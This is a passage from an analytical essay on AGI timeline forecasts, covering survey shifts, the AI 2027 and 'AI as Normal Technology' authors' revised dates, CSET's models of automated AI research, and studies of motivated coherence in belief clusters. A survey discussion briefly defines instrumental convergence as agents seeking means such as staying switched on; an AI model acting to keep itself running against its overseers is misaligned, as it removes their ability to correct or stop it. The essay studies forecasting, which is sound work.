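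They then compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). The popular questions included two typical timeline milestones. A well-known bet on when a machine will pass a Turing test scored only 0.27% of the maximum, and a question on machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that draw a feeble response, scored 6.34%.

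The factor of nine is a very rough estimate because it comes from only eight raters. All eight were relatively sceptical superforecasters, who tended to value questions about concrete harm more than the experts did. Even the best question left most of the raters' uncertainty unresolved. The study supports the modest conclusion that asking people what would change their minds works better than picking questions they find interesting.

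### When short-term predictions agree

In 2025 some of the best-known opponents on AGI dates tried something similar. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had named three open technical disagreements that May in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025): how far current methods can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future AI will remain a tool. The second became the subject of a CSET workshop in July, attended by researchers from AI companies, universities, government and civil society.

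Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* both attended a CSET workshop that month, apparently the same one. They and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he published in November with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the five *AI 2027* authors: Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland.

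Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, several of them about policy. The most relevant to timelines concern "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would no longer be one if strong AGI were built and deployed within ten years. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

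They also thought AI could match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and named ARC-AGI-3 as a possible example. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on it in 2026 therefore favour neither side. The argument about Alice and Bob implies that people who agree on the odds of everything in the near future should not expect near-term events to reduce their disagreement.

Real agreement is less exact than that, but when two views make only slightly different predictions, it takes many findings to decide between them. If a finding has a 60% chance under one view and a 50% chance under the other, observing it shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.2. Someone who started at even odds would need about 12 such findings, all independent and favoring the same view, to reach 9 to 1.

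*When AI Builds AI*, the CSET report on the workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), suggests another reason why evidence may not settle the matter. It describes four ways the automation of AI research could unfold.

| Model | As AI takes over more research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Gains build on one another and bottlenecks soon give way | AI far more capable than people, who drop out of the research |
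| Fizzle | The extra research is too little to keep gains compounding | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the whole | A manageable pace, with people closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Possibly very fast progress, with people still central |

In all four, AI does a growing share of the work at first, so a report that automation is increasing fits all of them. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that stalls. Toner and colleagues found that each group could use its assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard, those who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects it to the computer. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect slow progress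 can reply that these were the easiest tasks to specify and check.

Both excuses are at least partly testable. Better software should remove the first problem, and if the second excuse is right, progress should slow when AI reaches messier work. The workshop proposed tracking AI's progress from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting a research strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages, and they warn that evidence from those stages may not appear until shortly before full automation. Evidence could come sooner from another of their indicators, which is whether people keep having to take on new kinds of research work as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that would support the expanding-pie model.

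### A question the two sides now answer differently

Conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about whether AI will automate research from disagreement about what would happen if it did. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to establish what experts in general believe, but a survey like this can show at which step two forecasters disagree.

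The agreement about the near future no longer holds. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought AI would probably replace human researchers at a leading company in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a much lower chance. A workshop looking for a strongly held near-term disagreement today could start with that question.

The table uses invented numbers to show how forecasts might change once it is known whether AI has replaced human researchers at a leading AI company by the end of 2027.

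| | Short timeline | Long timeline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Chance of AGI by 2035, before the answer is known | 83% | 10% | 73 points |
| The same, if it happens | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| The same, if it doesn't | 65% | 8% | 57 points |

Either answer would bring these two people's forecasts closer, though most of the gap would remain. They would first have to agree on what counts as replacing researchers, because a company could plausibly announce an automated search for better settings as an automated researcher. If they wait until after the announcement to agree on a definition, each could choose the one that supports their own forecast.

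## Forecasts that did move, and what moved them

Forecasters change their dates, sometimes by decades. In 2021, Eli Lifland predicted that AGI would arrive in 2060, and four years later he predicted 2031. The dates given in surveys of AI researchers have also changed a lot. When forecasters explain such a change, they mostly say that AI is progressing faster or slower than they expected. They rarely mention what intelligence is, how much built-in structure a mind needs or how quickly firms adopt technology.

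### Researchers and forecasting crowds

AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in all four of its surveys. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and every occupation (full automation of labour).

| Survey | Respondents | Drawn from | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation |
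|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two conferences | 2061 | – |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Six venues | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Six venues | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the date from the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues say the 2023 date is 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060 for the 2022 survey. The discrepancy probably comes from how the answers were processed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline year depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves.

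The forecast date barely moved in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier before the end of 2024. Part of the first shift could reflect the wider range of venues surveyed, but the second cannot, because AI Impacts drew on six venues both before and after it.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from about 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by just over a third, which looks more like a general change in the expected pace of AI than a new opinion about a particular obstacle, though medians can't confirm this. Different people answer each survey, so nobody can check whether those who moved their forecasts earlier also changed their minds about scaling or the missing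 capabilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The data behind this are thin, and AI Impacts' respondents have not followed the pattern. The wait they forecast fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and only eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passing of time.

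The Metaculus forecast has moved even further on the site's harder question. The median for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and October 2032 by July 2026. The date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. That date can slip without forecasters becoming more sceptical about AI, because nobody has yet run all the required tests on one system. Different volunteers may also be answering.

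The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it could check whether members who change their dates also change their other answers. The medians in its June 2026 update don't even show how many members changed their dates.

### Two forecasters who moved by decades

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* has the fullest records of individuals' forecasts, going back to 2018 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, though some of the older figures are answers to slightly different questions. These are Lifland's medians and his reasons.

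| When | Median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly shared another forecaster's figures, and assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgets exactly; probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's move to an earlier date |
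| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgets; partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, with an allowance for its being wrong |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a rebuilt model |

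Lifland's forecast date moved 29 years earlier before it started moving later again. Fifteen of those years came from the two changes whose causes he no longer remembers clearly, one of which was the largest. He is unusually frank about this, and people who explain their changes of mind more neatly may have forgotten just as much.

The clearest change came in 2022, when Lifland's predictions about two benchmarks turned out to be wrong and he roughly doubled his chance of transformative AI by 2036, from a little over 10% to about 20%. His median moved by ten years. As far as he says, only his belief about the speed of progress had changed. He was also easy to persuade, because in 2021 he was relying on someone else's numbers and a rule of thumb about who becomes interested in AI. Someone with five separate reasons for expecting AGI in 2060 would have had less cause to shift.

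Kokotajlo's forecast moved further and sooner. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project interprets these answers as medians of very roughly 2070 and 2050, so the ten-point increase corresponds to a median about twenty years earlier. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030.

That last step is hard to interpret because a point of no return is a different event from AGI and could come before or after it. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in the middle of the year, which may explain much of the change, but the project's history records no reason. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 by the following summer and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it stayed at 2027 for two years.

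In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks and then added time for everything the benchmarks leave out. He also said the argument probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on text) had already shaped his intuitions. So the argument may have put into words a change in his views that was already under way.

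### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Between the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025 and that November, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. The joint statement in Asterisk attributes these changes to events since publication and improvements to the forecasting model.

Some newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The year in the scenario had already stopped matching the view of its lead author, Kokotajlo. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

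The three moved their forecasts two to four years later but kept the rest of their linked beliefs. In the statement that gave the later dates, they still expected automated research to speed up progress dramatically and today's flaws to disappear. Their view of how AGI would arrive was no closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland has moved his forecast later by nearly as much as he once moved it earlier.

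In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, this time reporting mainly on the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The Automated Coder milestone is easy to confuse with AGI. Lifland's forecast for each moved about a year and a half earlier, but comparing his November forecast of 2035 for strong AGI with his April forecast of mid-2030 for an Automated Coder makes the shift look like four and a half years. Applying the year-and-a-half shift to the January medians for AGI gives roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland, both still later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027*.

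### New numbers in the same model

The April revision mostly changed the forecasting model's parameters, the numbers fed into it, rather than the model itself. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and recent AI models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

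Assuming a steady trend, we can estimate roughly how much each change moves a forecast. An illustrative starting point is an 80% horizon of one hour, with a working year counted as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Wait if a 3-year horizon is needed | Wait if a 1-year horizon is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time saves 19 months and the lower requirement another six, for a total of 25. Kokotajlo's date moved by less, about 18 months, partly because his model already included doublings getting faster. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, even though the update reports no change in the horizon he required. He had expected a longer wait, so the faster pace took more time off it.

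The two changes also had partly the same cause. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the same model was one of the new points on METR's trend. He therefore took one release as evidence both that AI was improving faster and that it had less far to go. He may be right on both counts, but this is weaker support than two separate findings would be.

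People also revise their forecasts without new numbers. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update, another forecaster first put his forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, he moved it slightly later and noted that his views weren't very stable.

### A new model

Changing a model can move its forecast by years or hardly at all. The rebuild in late 2025 pushed the project's forecast for a superhuman coder back by about five years, mostly for structural reasons. Lifland's personal forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model. Its forecast was December 2028, and he had said 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He now thinks his 2030 forecast looks better than the old model's. He trusts the new model more, so he adds less time to its results, and a future change to it should move his forecast more.

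The second change came in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the methods based on programmers' speed-up and on revenue, partly because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead were not sure that any finite time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. They gave most weight to the speed-up method, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did change how they would respond to new evidence. A disappointing result from METR's time horizons would now move their forecast less, and news about how much AI helps its own developers would move it more. In August they also agreed to leave non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, out of the forecast. Their supplementary notes had implied an allowance for these, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. If any earlier forecast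 did include an allowance, removing it would bring the date forward without any change of mind about AI, so the April and August figures may not be strictly comparable.

In the same update they graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. Technical progress had run at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The political forecasts had done worse. China had not visibly merged its AI projects into one national effort, and their biggest numerical error was about AI's prominence in public opinion. Neither failure made their dates later, because their models base the arrival of an Automated Coder on compute, software and research labour, not on politics.

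### The November revisions

Several people then changed their forecasts within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues had not expected AI to be speeding up research so much. They calculated that the report's estimate implied an acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, although in August they had judged that events were behind it. The two comparisons use different measures, but the reversal helps explain why they all began to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

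Zvi Mowshowitz lists Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the others who revised their views, but he doubts that the report alone caused the revisions. He writes on thezvi that many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He may be right about some of them, but the AI Futures Project had revised its dates twice that year and was still surprised.

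According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report partly changed the minds of some people who had been more sceptical, but one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. People who think the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory could accept METR's figure in full and still have little reason to change their forecasts.

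Forecasters' track records are mixed evidence about which way to revise forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that forecasters as a group should not revise much after overshooting that year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. His own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

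Errors like these should move some people's forecasts more than others'. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But a person can predict fast gains and still expect a late date if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett helped found. When benchmark scores rise faster than expected, people who based a late date on slow progress should bring it forward, while those who had already discounted the scores can keep theirs unless the systems also turn out to do more real work.

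## Shared reasons or a wish for consistency

Among the language researchers in the 2022 survey, doubts about scale went with concern about the carbon footprint of training large models. A model's emissions have no bearing on whether a larger one would work better, so something else must connect the two opinions. There are four main candidates, which apply equally to the beliefs that come with an AGI date:

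- One belief may imply another. Anyone who thinks AGI needs decades of feedback from deployment has to expect it late.
- A common cause may produce several beliefs. People who trust trend lines will tend to think both that scaling will keep working and that AI will soon gain the abilities it lacks.
- People may adjust their beliefs to fit one another, or to fit a favoured conclusion, without new evidence on each. This is motivated coherence.
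- People with matching beliefs may gather in the same workplaces, and therefore in the same survey samples. A survey that mixes two such groups will find correlations even if the beliefs are unrelated within each group.

Beliefs that share one good reason should count together as one piece of evidence, while a belief that somebody has adjusted to fit a forecast date should be left out.

### How a verdict changes the arguments for it

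Much of the evidence for motivated coherence comes from an invented lawsuit. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to act as the judge. Quest, a software company, was suing an investor called Smith for libel after he posted a warning about it online and it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the warning was well founded, whether it had caused the collapse, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

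Before hearing about the case, the students rated each point in a separate short story, on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the points again after giving a verdict. The main analysis covers 48 students; 26 ruled for Quest and 22 for Smith. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The third row of the table shows the average correlation across all pairs of points.

| | Before the case | After the verdict |
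|---|---|---|
| Support for Quest's side among students who ruled for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Support for Quest's side among students who ruled for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Average correlation between two points | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the newspaper and telephone comparisons | 0.28 | −0.65 |

The language researchers' beliefs about scale, understanding and AGI had correlations of 0.30 to 0.42. Opinions that had been nearly independent became about as closely correlated after people spent less than an hour on an invented case, so the size of a correlation cannot show whether good reasons produced it.

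In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed only Smith's past. Quest won 28% of the verdicts among students who read that Smith had a record of honest criticism, and 78% among those who read that he had a record of harming companies. Students' views on the other points moved the same way. Some of this shift is sensible, since a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded warning. But his past is irrelevant to whether the internet resembles a newspaper. On that point, and on whether to regulate online speech, the two groups' views differed too little to rule out chance (*p* = 0.12 and 0.28). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that opinions spread to loosely related points than that they spread to unrelated ones.

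Memory may shift as well. In a small version of the study, students tried to recall their original ratings a week after the verdict. Those who had ruled for Smith had originally averaged −0.30 but remembered −1.32, close to their view after the verdict. With only 18 people, this is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), but it is a reason to prefer dated records of forecasts to people's memories of them.

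### Thagard's network

Holyoak and Simon explain these results by constraint satisfaction, the idea behind a computer model called ECHO that the philosopher Paul Thagard built to weigh rival explanations. Each claim in the model has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Claims that support each other have positive links, and rival claims have negative ones. The model updates every claim repeatedly until the network settles. If *a* is a claim's activation and *n* is the total input from its neighbours, the usual rule for a positive input is

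new *a* = *a* × (1 − *d*) + *n* × (1 − *a*),

where *d* makes activation fade without support. A mirror-image rule covers negative inputs.

Suppose five beliefs each have a link of strength 0.1 to the conclusion "AGI will come soon", and *d* is 0.05. Everything starts at zero except one belief, which gets a slight push upwards. The network settles with the conclusion at 0.86 and all five beliefs at 0.63, although four of them never received any evidence. A slight push downwards gives the same numbers with minus signs.

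Beliefs can rationally influence each other in both directions. The earlier forecaster gives even odds to a short world and a long one, and each of the five beliefs is 75% likely to be true in the short world and 25% likely in the long one. Learning that one belief is true should raise the chance of the short world to 75%, and so the chance of each other belief from 50% to 62.5%. The forecaster then has no reason to update further, but in the network, support keeps going round the loop and strengthens the beliefs it came from.

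According to Simon and Holyoak's *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (2002), early consistency theories in social psychology never gave a general account of how people form attitudes and reach decisions, but network models revived them. Psychologists had often thought that people make their opinions consistent only after committing to a decision. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested this by telling students not to decide the Quest case until a prominent judge had ruled on a similar one. The students' opinions still became more consistent. The same happened when students were asked only to memorise or understand the case. These students had nothing to gain from either verdict, so people's opinions may become consistent even without a wish for consistency or a preferred conclusion.

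*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports similar shifts when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and among people with different attitudes. When participants switched to the other verdict, their view of the facts switched too. Dan Simon has also reported two-way influence in a task closer to forecasting, in which people judged whether a young couple would marry. None of this shows how much AGI forecasters do the same. They have had years to study the question and sometimes publish their reasons, while the students judged an unfamiliar case in one sitting.

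### When agreement is suspicious

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener says that human welfare matters more, he claims that giving to the opera is best for that too. If there were a hundred causes and the two aims were unrelated, the chance that the best cause for the arts was also the best for human welfare would be 1%. A link between the aims would raise the chance, but bias would often remain the likelier explanation for his claim.

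Beliefs about AGI usually depend on broader choices, so agreement between them is less surprising. If five questions were unrelated and each had two equally popular answers, one person in 16 would still give answers that all pointed to the same date. Chance could therefore explain one such person, but a whole camp of them needs another explanation. One belief may, for example, be a good reason for another.

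Lewis's most useful warning sign of bias is when someone accepts a new point that ought to affect a conclusion, then finds new reasons to keep that conclusion. Sceptics who replace each outdated reason with a new one fit this pattern, and so do believers in scaling who explain away each disappointing model. Lewis adds that a biased person can still be right, so bias is a reason to discount someone's arguments but doesn't refute them.

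It is reassuring when people volunteer beliefs that are awkward for their own side, as both camps did in their joint statement in Asterisk.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| One belief implies another | Hardly anyone holds the first belief and rejects the second |
| Common cause | The correlation shrinks among people who are alike in the shared habit, and the habit shows on other subjects |
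| Motivated coherence | Beliefs that people consider unrelated shift together once they lean towards a date |
| Gathering | The correlation shrinks within each workplace or social circle |

A version of the Quest experiment could test for motivated coherence directly. Forecasters would first rate their beliefs one at a time and say which ones are relevant to one another. The researchers would then give them strong evidence on one belief and repeat the questions. A shift in a belief that a forecaster had called unrelated would be hard to defend. For related beliefs, the forecaster's own earlier probabilities would show how large a shift is reasonable, as in the step from 50% to 62.5%. Lewis suggests checking whether the order in which people hear the arguments affects their forecasts. If people who hear about scaling first end up with earlier dates than people who hear about slow adoption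 first, even though both groups eventually hear everything, the arguments alone cannot explain their views.

Records of changed forecasts are a poor substitute for such an experiment. The *AI 2027* forecasters kept their other beliefs when they moved their dates later in 2025, but the change was small enough for those beliefs to fit either date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed two of his settings, partly because of one impressive model. This could have been motivated coherence or a sensible response to good evidence on both points. Lifland's move to an earlier date in mid-2024 points more towards gathering, since he attributes it partly to time spent around people with shorter timelines.

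### Slow change and long arguments

The best evidence for a common cause comes from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics and the concerned group differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everybody or that humanity will survive alongside something more intelligent than itself.

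These habits could easily produce linked beliefs about timelines. The sceptics argued that dangerous AI would need fundamental breakthroughs and better robots, and that firms would be slow to adopt it. Members of the concerned group argued that combining or extending existing methods might be enough, and that AI would speed up its own development.

However, the sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that AGI would arrive this century. If a general belief in slow change shaped all their views, it should have made them less confident. That belief seems to have mattered more for what they expected to happen after AGI arrived, though the two groups may still differ on when this century it will arrive.

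The way participants were recruited also makes the cause hard to identify. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. So the two groups differed in training and social circle as well as in habits of reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why the groups reason differently, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, so they might have been more conscientious.

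A commenter on the Institute's online summary objected that trust in long arguments is a difference in worldview only if the same people show it on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter suggested that the position itself forces people to argue this way. Sceptics can point out that nobody has built AGI, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and that takes several steps. If so, people make the long argument because they already hold the belief.

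A reply accepted this explanation but added that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. It also argued that people in AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters arguably have something at stake too, since their reputation rests on methods that favour gradual change. The main test of this common cause would be whether the difference persists in other debates, which the Institute lists as a question for future research.

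Other answers in the project are mild evidence that people don't simply follow their camp. The eleven concerned participants were asked how a year of economic growth above 15% would change their estimate of the danger. Six said they would lower their estimate and five said they would raise it. People repeating a shared line would have agreed more, though each participant could still have adjusted their own beliefs to make them consistent.

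Trust did divide along camp lines. The concerned group would have learned a good deal from news that leading alignment researchers had become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts. If people learn mainly from those who already reason as they do, beliefs that have clustered for any reason will tend to stay clustered.

### Knowledge, workplaces and the carbon footprint

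Field found that people's beliefs about AI correlated with how well they knew ideas from AI safety. Among those who knew scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

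Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the correlation between familiarity and worry could arise either way. The small effect of his reading experiment is weak evidence against his explanation.

Familiarity this weakly related to people's beliefs could not explain much of the clustering anyway. If *x* and *y* are two beliefs and *z* is a suspected common cause, the correlation between the beliefs among people with the same *z* is roughly

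(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ₂ × *r*ᵧ₂) / √((1 − *r*ₓ₂²) × (1 − *r*ᵧ₂²)),

where *r*ₓᵧ is the correlation between the beliefs, and *r*ₓ₂ and *r*ᵧ₂ are their correlations with *z*. Suppose the beliefs correlate at 0.36, as in the middle of the range for the language researchers, and each correlates at 0.23 with familiarity. Comparing only equally familiar people would lower the correlation to 0.32. A common cause would have to correlate at 0.6 with both beliefs to explain all of it. Trust in trends or in long arguments might be that important, but the surveys did not measure either.

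Field's averages can also be used to estimate how much correlation gathering alone could produce. The safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, scored about 1.3 points lower than academics and people in industry on the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, and about 1.2 points higher on the statement that existing methods can produce it. Even if the two opinions were unrelated within every group, mixing the groups in these proportions would produce a correlation of about −0.08. With equal numbers of safety researchers and others, it would be about −0.21. Gathering could therefore explain much of the clustering at a meeting that brings the two sides together, but far less in a broad survey. Both estimates depend on the answers of about ten safety researchers.

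Participants' views on one of Field's statements, that some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, hardly correlated with their other beliefs, so the statement fell outside the clusters. A general wish for consistency might have led participants to align these views with one camp or the other. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence against such a wish, because participants may not have seen AI welfare as part of the argument.

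Several of the explanations could fit the link between concern about carbon footprints and doubts about scale. Somebody who thinks larger models achieve little has a good reason to object more to their emissions, because the same pollution brings less benefit. Working at a university that cannot afford large models could be a common cause, since it might lead researchers to dislike both the focus on scale and its emissions. Motivated coherence would produce the same correlation. But a single common cause could hardly explain the rest of that survey, because concern about carbon went with doubts about scale in one group of opinions and with seeing progress towards AGI in another.

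### People with unusual combinations

The easiest explanation to test is that one belief implies the other, because informed people who hold the first and reject the second are evidence against it. Several people in the debate combine beliefs that are usually held by different sides.

| Person | Usual with short timelines | Usual with long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | General methods with more computing power win in the end | Today's language models are the wrong method |
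| Yann LeCun | In 2024, thought his own proposal might work within about a decade | Language models cannot reach human-level intelligence |
| François Chollet | Was ready to count quick gains on ARC-AGI-3 as real progress towards AGI | More skill from more training is not more intelligence |
| Scott Alexander | Even odds of AGI by 2034 | After AGI, a median of ten years before AI does half of knowledge-work jobs |
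| Ege Erdil | The economy responds within about five years of AI that can do any remote job | That AI is about 30 years away |

These cases show that someone can have faith in computing power without having faith in language models, and that a person's view on AGI does not determine their view on adoption. The main exception is the belief that AGI needs decades of feedback from deployment, which is inconsistent with an early date. Nobody in the table combines the two. A late date does not require that belief, however, since Erdil reaches one without it.

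Mixed views are also some evidence against strong motivated coherence, because these people have kept beliefs that don't fit well with their side. But they are a poor sample, because unusual positions help make people well known and a list like this one picks out the surprising cases. The Cybernews survey is a better check because, as far as its published results show, it did not select people for their views on these questions. In that survey, at least 19 researchers both gave an early date and thought a breakthrough was needed.
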